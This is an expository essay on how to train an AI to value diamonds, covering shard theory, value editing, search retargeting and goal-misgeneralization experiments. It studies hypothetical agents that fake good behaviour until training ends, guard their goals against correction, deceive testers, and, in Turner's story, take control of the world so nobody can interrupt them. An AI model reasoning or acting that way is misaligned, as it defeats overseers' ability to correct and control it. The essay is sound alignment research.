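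People are the main evidence for the theory. Each brain forms its own concepts after birth, so genes can't contain instructions to value the brain cells that represent friends. Quintin Pope said in a 2023 interview with AXRP that the genome determines the rough structure of the cortex at birth but stores little information about behaviour in it. Yet people end up caring about friends, and some of them about diamonds. Programmers face the same difficulty as genes do, because the concepts inside a neural network aren't labelled. Pope also thought that brains and language models learn in similar ways, mostly by predicting what comes next, with a small amount of reward to direct the result.

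The human example shows that reward can tie decisions to things in the world, but not that a trainer can choose which things. In the same interview, Pope leaned towards thinking that no general method exists for giving an AI an arbitrary goal, and preferred to imitate the process that gives people their values. Turner's story needs only a schedule of rewards that works for diamonds, which is a weaker requirement than a general method.

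### Giving the network a diamond concept

Training begins with a large network that learns by predicting parts of text, images and other data from the rest. The data contain more about diamonds than usual. The trainers then add a memory and connect the network to a robot body. The robot learns to move by imitating recordings of people in a simulation, then practises in the real world. In some of the recordings, people walk to diamonds because they want them. To predict where these people will go, the network has to represent where the diamonds are.

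The trainers have not given any rewards yet. These first steps are meant to ensure the network can recognize diamonds before it has any goals. Otherwise, the first rewards might tie its decisions to something cruder, such as a bright patch in the camera image.

Turner did not expect advanced AI to come from a robot trained like this. Language models that reason in words seemed a more likely route, but Turner found it easier to think about an agent that learns from reward.

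### The first rewards

The trainers now reward the robot for going near diamonds. Turner has them use a policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized actions less likely. In its simplest form, the change after one action is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, Δθ is the change in them, R is the reward, and α sets the step size. π(a | s) is the probability the network gives action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction.

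Many changes to the network would make the robot more likely to approach a diamond, but Turner expects training to find one that uses what the network has already learned. The network can already recognize diamonds and walk towards things, so it only has to connect the two. The resulting reflex, to go to a diamond if there is one, is the beginning of a diamond shard.

But a diamond is also a gem, a shiny thing and an object, so each reward strengthens the tendency to approach all of these. The trainers therefore add contrast cases, which are scenes without a diamond where the robot gets a penalty for approaching. The table shows how robots following four simple rules would fare in some of Turner's scenes.

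| Scene | "Go to objects" | "Go to shiny things" | "Go to gems" | "Go to diamonds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| Sapphire | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Stays away |
| White shiny object | Penalty | Penalty | Stays away | Stays away |
| Five chairs | Penalty | Stays away | Stays away | Stays away |

The sapphire is the only one of these scenes that separates "go to gems" from "go to diamonds". A simplified robot shows how it does so. Suppose that the robot's probability of approaching, p, depends on just two weights, one for its gem concept and one for its diamond concept. It approaches half the time at first. If approaching brings a reward R and staying away brings nothing, the policy-gradient formula changes the weight of each active concept by an average of

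α · R · p(1 − p).

Let α be 1, with a reward of 1 for approaching a diamond and −1 for approaching a sapphire. A diamond activates both the diamond concept and the gem concept, so it raises both weights by 0.25. A sapphire activates only the gem concept and lowers its weight by 0.25. After one scene of each kind, the gem weight is back at zero and the diamond weight is 0.25. If the trainers had used only diamonds, the two weights would have kept rising together.

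To improve the odds, Turner suggests that the trainers could put a label reading "diamond" under the stone to activate the concept more strongly. If they had tools for reading the network, they could also check which concepts each scene activates and adjust the scenes until only the diamond concept matched the pattern of rewards. Training could still succeed despite a few mistakes, because the diamond shard only has to be the strongest influence on the robot. For example, a reward that the robot got by accident near a wall might slightly strengthen a habit of turning around at walls without outweighing the diamond shard.

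Contrast cases rule out only the correlates that someone thinks to test, and Soares doubted that the agent would end up wanting diamonds at all. If the agent were already advanced and loved shiny objects, it might avoid them during training to keep the penalties from changing what it wanted. Turner expects the robot to be too simple for this at first, because it reacts to what is in front of it and doesn't know about the training process. But a network trained on large amounts of text would probably have learned about reinforcement learning before its first reward. Turner's argument would then depend on the robot being unable to use that knowledge in its plans.

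### Why the story needs no exact definition

Unlike a diamond-making AIXI, Turner's agent makes decisions using the same diamond concept that it uses to understand the world, so its goal doesn't have to be translated into the terms of its world model. The more strongly something activates this concept, the more strongly the shard favours approaching it. The agent is therefore drawn to typical diamonds, and if the same shard still guides it when it becomes more intelligent, it will plan for futures that contain them.

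Turner's approach doesn't require anyone to decide how pure a diamond must be or whether lonsdaleite counts. Turner points out that people come to love diamonds without settling such questions. The approach can leave them open partly because Turner asks for less than Yudkowsky did. Someone who only wants lots of diamonds can ignore borderline cases as long as the agent makes plenty of ordinary ones, but those cases matter for a maximizer because some strange object might activate its diamond concept more strongly than a real diamond does.

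### Wanting more diamonds

An agent that likes diamonds might be satisfied with one. Turner expects ordinary rewards to partly correct this, because the parts of the diamond shard that pursue diamonds more aggressively will reach more of them and grow stronger. The trainers also offer the agent lotteries, such as a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They penalize the agent for choosing the two and reward it for taking the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average.

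An agent that cared much less about each additional diamond would choose the certain two. For example, if it valued n diamonds at √n, two diamonds would be worth 1.41 and the gamble only 1.12. The penalties would weaken this preference and push the agent towards counting every diamond equally. But a lottery over five diamonds can't determine how the agent will value the millionth, and Turner claims an effect only on choices that the agent sees as similar. The lotteries might also make the agent care a little more about reward itself.

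### A diamond at the end of every task

The tasks get harder as training continues. At first the agent walks to a diamond, but later it has to win simulated chess games or get through real mazes. When it finishes a task, it ends up near a diamond and receives a reward. The trainers never reset it between tasks, so it remembers what it has done.

In a maze, the agent probably realizes that there is a diamond at the end. It explores, finds the way through and gets its reward. The update strengthens the diamond shard that made it search, along with habits that help in mazes. Training on chess also strengthens the diamond shard, along with a different set of habits. Because every task ends with a diamond, the diamond shard gets more reinforcement than any other and becomes active in the widest range of situations.

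The agent's choices also affect its training. *Shard Theory: An Overview* describes this as common in reinforcement learning, because a model's outputs influence what it will observe and therefore what its later updates will be based on. An agent that already looks for diamonds will get most of its later rewards while looking for diamonds. For this reason, Turner considers it very important to get the first shard right.

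Meanwhile, the network keeps learning to predict the world and forms more advanced concepts, some of which people may not share. One of these could replace the diamond concept in the agent's decisions. Turner thinks this is unlikely because the agent already gets the available reward by acting on its diamond shard, which leaves little to strengthen a replacement. In the simplified robot example, the average update, p(1 − p), was 0.25 when the robot approached half the time. Once it approaches 99% of the time, the same reward produces an average update of 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as large.

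A commenter on Turner's story was unsure that early training would have such lasting influence. Each update to a very large network changes it only slightly, so what it learns first may matter less. Each update also strengthens everything that contributed to a rewarded action, not only the leading shard. The commenter suspected that large networks generalize well because they keep many explanations of their data at once. If so, the contrast cases would still weaken "go to gems", which leads to penalties, but any rule that happened to match all the rewards would remain alongside "go to diamonds". The commenter added that Turner could still be right if successful parts of the network permanently take over the resources of unsuccessful ones early in training.

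By the end of this stage, the agent's simple reflexes have developed into general planning. The diamond shard can use the world model to predict where a plan would lead and revise the plan to get more diamonds, so the agent can pursue plans that nobody rewarded. Another shard pushes the agent to seek power, which was useful in many tasks, and a weaker one pushes it to seek human approval, which seldom led to reward. The agent is capable enough to steal diamonds from its trainers and to realize that it would do better to wait.

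### What Turner's story would need

The story requires a way to check, early in training, that a network has a diamond concept and that its decisions depend on it. Turner expects that researchers could study both questions in smaller networks, and cites experiments in which networks of different designs learned a dataset's examples in much the same order, with stronger networks getting further. If the early stages are similar in networks of all sizes, a small network could show whether the contrast cases work. Researchers would also need a better theory of how an agent's values develop to know whether the shard would last. Nobody has trained a robot to general intelligence by this route.

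Turner regards these as ordinary research questions. Making sure a network learns a concept early seems much easier than devising a scoring rule that a superintelligent agent can't exploit. The comparison is reasonable for the stages up to general capability, because trainers could run many of them as experiments and start again if they failed. Turner has since republished the story with only small changes, including the warning that it does not aim at a maximizer.

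### Training in many worlds

A few months earlier, in July 2022, a self-described layman on an online forum proposed a different kind of training. This plan does aim at a maximizer, and tries to teach the agent utility rebinding by practice. The agent starts as a language model, so that it has many human concepts, and learns to make diamonds in various simulated and physical worlds. The simulated worlds differ in their subatomic physics, so the agent has to recognize diamond whatever its atoms are made of.

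In some worlds the agent chooses between machines that make diamond or something close to it. It can inspect their parts and gets a reward for picking the right machine, which forces it to learn some physics. In other worlds it can tamper with its own sensors, and training discourages this. Later puzzles require the agent to notice that it is a physical object and to modify its own hardware or software without taking control of its reward. The trainers initially remove any mention of programming and machine learning from the language model's data so that the agent becomes good at physics before it becomes good at changing itself.

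The plan starts with an agent based on a language model, and such agents now exist. The set of puzzles doesn't. Each puzzle has to teach the right lesson while needing so little computing power that the agent can't become dangerous, and the proposer thought designing enough of them would take a long time. People would also have to write all the simulated physics. An agent that had coped with a hundred invented kinds of subatomic particle might do well with another of the same sort, but real physics could differ from all the simulations in a way nobody had imagined.

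One reply objected that phrases such as "train it on this so that it learns that" assume what the plan is supposed to achieve. An agent with other goals could behave well in every puzzle and wait for training to end. The proposer had also noticed, while writing, that the agent's most important abilities might come from some internal process that the rewards didn't control. The proposal ended with a promise to think more about this.

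### Setting the value of a concept by hand

Reward affects an agent's values only indirectly. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI resembling the human brain might work, suggested in 2023 that programmers change the values directly. In his example, someone hears from the person they admire most that the moon is wonderful. They might start gazing at the moon, collecting moon-themed cards and hoping to become an astronaut. In Byrnes's account, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a value. In this example, the second part has given the idea of the moon a very high value, which affects every thought that includes it.

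Byrnes assumes an AI with the same two parts. Programmers train it until it understands a concept, find the activity in its network that corresponds to the concept, and raise the concept's value directly. Byrnes's example was "human flourishing". Diamond should be easier, because it is a physical thing that a network could learn to recognize from examples.

As a simple model, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts:

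V(thought) = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value of part i and wᵢ is how much that part contributes to the thought. Suppose that the programmers set the value of "diamond" to 10 and the value of everything else to 0. If "diamond" makes up 80% of the thought of making a diamond, the thought has a value of 8. But the thought of hanging up a poster of a diamond also includes "diamond", and if that makes up half of it, its value is 5. The figures are invented, but the problem is a real one for this plan. Just as the moon-lover collects cards, the agent may become a fan of diamonds who also likes pictures of them.

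Finding the right activity in the network is difficult too, because videos of people talking about diamonds might activate the concept of someone saying "diamond" rather than the concept of diamonds. The programmers also have to change the agent's values after it understands diamonds but before it can resist the change. If they set every other value to zero, the agent may not recharge its battery. Byrnes suggested letting the old values fade gradually while the agent learned to value whatever helped it to get diamonds. The agent might then come to value some of those things for their own sake.

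Byrnes called the plan mediocre and did not know whether it would work. By the end of 2025, Byrnes was more pessimistic, writing in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) that the plan had severe issues that might have no solution. The main concern was that an agent keeps learning after the change. As it discovers new facts and options, its concept may come to cover different things, in ways the programmers cannot control. This is the utility rebinding problem again, applied to a learned concept. The plan also needs an AI that learns as the brain does, and nobody yet knows how to build one. Byrnes's other idea, to build in something like human social instincts, also seemed to have severe issues, and Byrnes had no better idea.

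### Redirecting the planner

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed "Just Retarget the Search", which would leave the agent's existing values alone and change what its planner works towards. The proposal assumes that the network contains a concept of the intended goal and has developed a general-purpose search, a planning process that can look for ways to achieve whatever goal it receives as input. Someone with good enough tools for reading the network would find the concept and the search, then make the concept the search's goal.

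If this worked for diamond, reward would not have to shape the agent's motives, and the agent's earlier goals would not matter. Wentworth considered choosing the target a major remaining difficulty, since giving a superintelligence a slightly wrong goal might be fatal. That choice is easy with diamond, but the target could still stop making sense if the agent's ontology changed. Wentworth also thought programmers might have to express the target in the network's internal language, rather than find it there ready-made, and repeat the redirection as training went on.

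Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argued at length about whether a trained network contains a planner that anyone could redirect. One critic pointed out that a network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It has to rely on shortcuts to find a few promising ones, and those shortcuts may suit only its original goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose rules for recognizing a winning position would be of little use if someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible.

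Wentworth replied that many shortcuts work for a whole range of goals. In a maze, a planner can ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to its destination, which gives useful guidance wherever the destination is. People also often take on unfamiliar tasks. Wentworth's examples, all from one colleague, included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Such a planner would use itself to solve smaller problems, and the programmers would change only its overall goal. The critic accepted that a network could work like this, but still expected real systems to be more specialized. An agent could then have the right goal, diamond, but be much worse at pursuing it than at pursuing the goals it trained on.

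*The Plan*, Wentworth's update from December 2025, still has redirecting the search as its last step. The main obstacle comes earlier, in understanding abstraction well enough to read a network's concepts reliably. Wentworth regarded the work on natural latents as initial progress and was still looking for the next advance. The less understood side of the problem was how a network comes to represent the structure of its surroundings, which programmers would need to know to find the concept "diamond" inside it.

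### A sense of taste for diamond

All these proposals rely on a concept that the network learns mainly from pictures, words or simulations. An essay from 2024 starts instead from how animals find food. An animal needs sugar and fat, and it has to tell them apart from things that only look like food. Its tongue and nose respond to the chemicals themselves rather than relying on a definition, and its brain learns what food looks like from experiences that these senses confirm. Taste and smell are also harder to fool than sight. The essay notes that people have replaced far more of what they see with films and video games than of what they eat with synthetic ingredients.

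A diamond-making agent could similarly have a sensor that responds to diamond itself. It would learn that a picture of a diamond on a screen is not a diamond, because the sensor would not respond to the screen. This would be an improvement on AIXI's webcam, which AIXI could cover with a picture, but artificial sweeteners show that chemical senses can be fooled too. The essay's author agreed that the tongue can be fooled and hoped only that it would take a lot of effort.

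The comparison with food also fails because eating uses food up, so an animal can't get repeated rewards from the same piece. An agent with a diamond sensor could keep getting rewards by touching one diamond forever. If it had to consume diamonds to get its reward, it would destroy what it was supposed to make. Training therefore still needs a way to reward the agent for accumulating diamonds without consuming them, and to extend that from objects it can touch to the rest of the universe. The author thought this would take clever work and, instead of attempting it, turned to the training of language models.

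## Would the agent want diamonds, or only what went along with them?

Turner's story works only if the rewards make the agent want diamonds and not something else. In October 2022, Soares published a short critique of the story with three objections. The first two are about training. Tasks that teach the robot to think may also give it goals that have nothing to do with diamonds, and a goal that seems to be about diamonds may really be about something that went along with them in training. The third is about reflection, and applies only once the agent has goals and is intelligent enough to examine them.

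### Goals picked up while learning to think

Soares expected that a robot trained only to walk to diamonds would never learn to think, because the task doesn't require it. To get a more capable agent, the trainers would have to set harder tasks. But each reward would then strengthen everything that had helped the agent succeed, including drives to understand the world or to use memory efficiently.

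Turner expects the diamond shard to become the strongest because every task ends with a diamond. But curiosity also helps in almost every task, from chess to mazes. If the agent comes to value learning for its own sake, that goal may be nearly as strong as the diamond shard and active in nearly as many situations.

Something similar has happened on a small scale. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were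 now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

Turner replied that the story already included tasks that require thought, and that any task with a clear end and plenty of room for improvement would do. Turner also suggested how such training might take the agent beyond human skill. Simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts, who tend to know which facts matter but weigh them badly. A network that learned its skills by imitating people might likewise outdo them once rewards had adjusted when it used each skill. Turner admitted that this would take a lot of data, and did not think the disagreement depended on it.

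Turner was happy to accept the extra goals, since the story isn't meant to produce a pure maximizer. If a curious agent controlled a galaxy and spent 99% of its resources on research, the remaining 1% would still make far more diamond than exists on Earth. That is a fair answer for Turner's purposes, but it doesn't help with Yudkowsky's problem, in which any resources spent on research are a loss.

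Readers of the exchange argued about whether human evolution supports Soares. One asked whether people would give up having children as they became more intelligent, just because evolution had also made them curious. Another answered that birth rates do tend to fall as education and income rise, and that a population whose birth rate stays below replacement eventually dies out. The example suits Turner's modest aim better than Yudkowsky's, since most people still want children but hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible.

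### Glitter, cut stones and being near a diamond

Soares's second objection was that training would produce many goals that were only roughly about diamonds. His examples were wanting glittering things, wanting stones cut in particular styles, and wanting to be near a diamond rather than wanting one to exist. Each of these could earn the same rewards in training as a desire for diamonds, but would lead to very different behaviour in an agent that could act freely.

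| What the agent wants | A scene that would reveal it | What it might do when free |
|---|---|---|
| Glitter | A heap of broken glass | Cover planets with mirrors |
| Cut stones | Cut glass next to a rough diamond | Cut any clear material into gems |
| Being near a diamond | A chance to have 100 diamonds made far away | Keep one diamond and guard it |
| Diamonds | All of the above | Make diamonds |

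Turner's contrast cases, such as the sapphire that the robot must not approach, deal with the first two rows. Nearness is harder to rule out because the trainers reward the robot for approaching diamonds, so it is always near one when it gets the reward. One critic expected the agent mostly to want to be close to lots of diamonds, and thought it might never think of making more.

Turner answered that the trainers could add diamond-making to the tasks, but probably wouldn't need to. People often want things that nobody has rewarded them for. Turner, for example, liked the idea of building Dyson swarms, clouds of solar collectors around a star. This shows that a goal can extend to things outside a learner's experience, but not that it will extend the way the trainers intended.

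Turner mainly replied by asking why Soares expected the agent to want correlates of diamonds instead of diamonds, rather than both. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the successful agent ends up wanting to acquire diamonds, be near them, see them and produce them. Turner agreed that the right shard might fail to form and called this a primary way the story could go wrong. But Turner thought fairly simple measures would plausibly prevent it, and treated it as a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

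### Can a few mistaken rewards matter?

The trainers may introduce a correlate by making mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they give 1,000 rewards, ten of them for approaching clear quartz that they mistook for diamond. "Go to diamonds" then matches 990 of the rewards, while "go to diamonds and clear quartz" matches all 1,000. How much stronger does the second rule become?

If a rule's influence grows in proportion to the number of rewards it matches, the second rule ends up only about 1% stronger. It ends up 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as strong if influence doubles with each match. The critic who raised the problem expected exponential growth, which would let even a handful of mistakes determine what the agent wanted. Turner expected something closer to proportional growth, at least for mistakes of this sort. Neither offered measurements. The critic later said that the argument didn't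 depend on exponential growth, since very long training or strong competition between shards could have the same effect.

Turner also argued that the timing would protect the diamond shard. When the rewards begin, the network already has a diamond concept but has never seen the trainers at work, so it has no concept of their habits to connect to its decisions. The critic replied that the network would only have to pick up a simple pattern in the trainers' mistakes, such as the quartz. Besides, the network has to put "approach diamonds" together from its concepts of diamonds, movement and itself, so that concept isn't ready-made either.

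The critic seems right that a simple pattern would be enough. Diamond is a favourable case, though, because the trainers can test every stone in a laboratory before they use it. The critic accepted that the trainers might avoid mistakes entirely with diamonds, and was more worried about training an AI on human values, where people are bound to make mistakes.

### Does it matter what the agent learns first?

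Turner assumes in his replies that what the agent learns early will last. This is an assumption about path dependence, which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. A small early intervention can have a large effect on the finished model if path dependence is high, but if it is low, the diamond shard gains little from having formed first.

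The commenter who doubted that early training would have a lasting influence on a large network gave a mathematical reason. Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Small updates keep a large network in a region where the loss is close to a straight-line function of the parameters. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so each example would produce the same update whatever the network had learned before. If uᵢ is the update from example i, then

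θ_final = θ_start + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

In this extreme case, a network that learned about diamonds first and chess second would be identical to one that learned about them in the opposite order, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum.

The commenter was far from sure that real networks behave like this. Developers usually train larger networks on more data, and the extra updates might make up for each update being smaller. But relying on extra updates would conflict with Turner's expectation that a well-prepared network needs few examples, so the trainers might have to use more examples or larger updates. An agent's influence on its own later training is a second source of path dependence.

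The commenter's broader complaint was that Turner's story seemed too good to be true, because the ways real training differs from ideal statistical learning turn out to be just what alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason for the story to fail, and that people may have the same useful property because of how their brains learn.

Neither side had direct evidence. Turner cites experiments on the order in which networks learn, and remarks that crows pass developmental milestones in basically the same order as human babies. Both help predict what a large network will learn first, but they don't show whether the first things it learns will still control its behaviour at the end of training.

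### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on correlates predate this argument and used much simpler agents. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

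This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The rewards in training were correct, but an agent with the goal "move right" would have earned the same rewards as one with the goal "get the coin".

An agent that runs past a coin sometimes hits it by accident, so the raw scores can be misleading. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. The trained agent did not go looking for the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

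When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to pursue it in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in it.

The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within an area around the corner, making the area larger for each new agent. The agents trained with larger areas did better, but they still used location as a guide until the area was quite large, even though "go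 to the corner" no longer matched the rewards perfectly.

Another maze experiment comes closer to the choice between diamonds and glitter. An agent that had learned to go to a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so a trainer who assumed it had learned to seek lines would have been wrong. Since the rewards had not favoured colour over shape, the preference came from the network's design and the way it learned.

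Different parts of one agent can learn different correlates. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic still gave its highest estimate just in front of the wall, but the actor walked through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to be at the wall.

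Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal definition. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its path is easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of a mechanism without one. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it reliably went to the wrong square, but less than 7% when it got stuck.

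*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how little reward is too little. This matters for diamonds because Turner would count an agent that spent half its resources on diamonds and half on mirrors as a success, even though a true maximizer would have made twice as much diamond.

### Two goals in one network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied the internals of one of the maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project Turner supervised. The agent was a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. The researchers put the cheese elsewhere and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at some point between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner.

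The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. The researchers used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach it. Always guessing that it would was 71.4% accurate. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps it would have to walk. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had at least two goals and that the situation affected which one it pursued.

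They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, and in 11 of them the high numbers marked where the cheese was. To test whether these 11 channels affected the agent's choices, they replaced the numbers in them with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the position of the cheese, with a little other information.

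The researchers could also steer the agent. They often got it to ignore the real cheese and walk to a place they chose by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the agent's average probability per step of following the path to the target was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found. Their control was weaker for targets far from the usual route to the corner.

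This is encouraging for Wentworth's idea of redirecting a network's search, but the edit only changed where the network represented the cheese as being, much as an altered picture of the maze would. The network still tended to head for the corner. Turning a cheese-seeker into a diamond-seeker would require replacing the goal itself.

The study gives some support to Turner's "in addition to", because a goal about the intended object formed alongside a goal about its usual location, and both remained active after training. But in more than a quarter of the mazes that forced a choice, the agent went to the usual location instead of the object. For an agent like Turner's, it would matter a great deal which goal it followed when the stakes were highest.

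### Searching for the scenes that expose a wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when ordinary training can settle on a correlate of the intended goal. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per level, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner scores 1 in 99% of levels and, at worst, 0 in the rest, so it averages at least 0.99. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may stop with the agent that always goes to the corner.

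In general, let α be the share of levels that expose the wrong goal, and let ε be how far below the best score training may stop. Whenever α ≤ ε, some agent passes training and still pursues the wrong goal afterwards. The theorem proves only that such an agent exists. Training may find that agent or a better one, depending on which goals the network learns most easily.

Their remedy is to train on regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

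G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, θ is the level, V is the average score, and the maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, π′. While the agent learns, an adversary looks for levels where its regret is high. The corner-seeker's average regret is at most 0.01 on the original levels, but it can be as high as 1 if the adversary always moves the cheese, so the agent has to learn to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of the best score on any mixture of the same levels.

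In grid-world experiments, standard training led to goal misgeneralization. Regret-based methods resisted it better, especially the more advanced ones, but they still failed in some cases because adversaries in practice don't find every level that would reveal the problem.

For diamonds, this would automate the search for contrast cases. The trainers wouldn't have to think of the sapphire themselves, as long as the adversary could put one in a scene. But the guarantee holds only if the adversary can create the revealing scene and the trainers can give the right reward in it. Both conditions are realistic for a robot in a room full of stones. For an agent that could spend a thousand years converting a planet, the trainers could build only a simulation, and they would have to know how much diamond the simulated planet contained.

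### What changes if the network already knows about diamonds?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses the coin experiment to explain how an AI could learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. The experiment is good evidence that this can happen. It is much weaker evidence about how often it would happen in a network like Turner's, because the agents in these games had no concept of a coin or of cheese before their first reward. They learned to interpret the screen by playing, and when the coin was always at the end, an agent could earn every reward without learning to recognize a coin.

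Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour correlates that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Learning to move right, for example, is simpler than learning what a coin looks like. But Turner's robot would be able to recognize diamonds before it got any rewards, so "go to diamonds" may be no harder for it to learn than "go to shiny things".

But such a network would also have concepts of shiny things, jewellery, expensive objects and whatever its trainers seem to approve of. Learning about the world first makes the right goal available, along with many more correlates of it. The theorem about rare revealing levels still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows. A well-informed agent that wanted jewellery would lose almost nothing in training if almost every diamond it met was in a ring.

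So trainers still have to rely mostly on contrast cases. The CoinRun results suggest that a few may be enough, but the maze results suggest that some correlates are harder to train away. In both games, however, the researchers varied the same feature in training that they later varied in the test. Trainers can vary a diamond's shine, colour and cut in the same way. To separate diamonds from nearness, they would have to reward the agent for diamonds that it made far away and never saw. They would need an instrument to detect those diamonds, and a high reading on the instrument would then be a new correlate.

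One reader proposed settling such questions by training a million agents with different reward schemes, measuring how close each came to valuing diamonds, and using the results to design the next batch. Repeating the work with bananas and chairs would show whether the lessons were specific to diamonds. The reader also warned that agents that seemed to be improving might only be getting better at deceiving their testers, so the researchers would need a reliable way to interpret the networks as well as observe the agents' behavior.

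## Would the goal survive reflection and hard planning?

Suppose training produces an agent that makes most of its decisions for the sake of diamonds. It could still stop making diamonds later. Once it can examine its own goals and workings, it may decide to change them. Once it can search through an enormous number of plans, it may find one that scores very highly on its concept of diamond but produces no diamond.

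### How the agent comes to know itself

The agent in Turner's story starts to reflect without being taught to, because it keeps learning to predict what it will observe, and much of that depends on what it does. If it is about to open a door, it can predict the view better by taking its own decision into account. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If that person expects to walk past the bag and leave the house, without foreseeing the craving, the prediction will be wrong. The agent's shards also depend on the situation, so to predict its own actions it has to learn which situations activate which shards.

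Later the agent learns to predict how training will change it. By then it sees that understanding itself would help with nearly everything it wants, so it reads about machine learning and keeps records of its own activity. Turner expects a capable agent to find material on machine learning even if the trainers have kept it out of the training data.

### Why the agent would guard its goal

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* argues that the agent will avoid plans that would make it lose interest in diamonds. It chooses plans by predicting how many diamonds they will lead to, and it predicts that it would make fewer if it lost interest. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal about the future. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone halfway through a long nuclear disarmament project whose friend offers them a drug that would leave them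 blissfully content with the world as it is. The person would refuse because they want the project to succeed.

This doesn't mean that the agent would refuse every risk to its goal. Suppose that an upgrade would multiply its diamond production by k but has a probability q of leaving it with no interest in diamonds at all. An agent that values every diamond equally, as Turner's lotteries encourage it to, would accept the upgrade if

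k · (1 − q) > 1.

If the upgrade doubles production, the agent accepts any risk below 50%. If it raises production a thousandfold, the agent accepts any risk below 99.9%. A patient agent would make the upgrade safer first, but an agent with a rival close behind might take the risk.

Turner's agent therefore has its own alignment problem. It wants to become more capable, but further training could strengthen its desire for power at the expense of its desire for diamonds, because power helps with most tasks. The agent has some advantages over human researchers. It can read and edit its own parameters, and it can test an update on an isolated copy while several copies of its present self watch for changes in what the copy wants. It can reject changes it can't interpret. If a bad change gets through, it can restore a saved version, provided that it still wants to. In the story it also takes control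 of the world, so nobody can interrupt this work.

These precautions should catch sudden changes better than gradual ones. One commenter contrasted a drug like heroin, which creates an obvious new desire, with the gradual shift in a person's political opinions as the culture around them changes. If many concepts lie close to "diamond", training could move the agent's goal from one to the next in steps too small to cause inner conflict. An agent that compared each new version of itself only with the previous one might approve every step. Comparing each version with the original saved copy would be safer, as long as the original could still understand what the new version was thinking about.

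### From shards to a utility function

The agent still has several desires, some for diamonds and weaker ones for things such as power, reward and winning games. These desires sometimes lead it to choices it has reason to regret. For example, it might go to look at some nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it had acquired the distant ones first, it could still have looked at the nearby ones afterwards.

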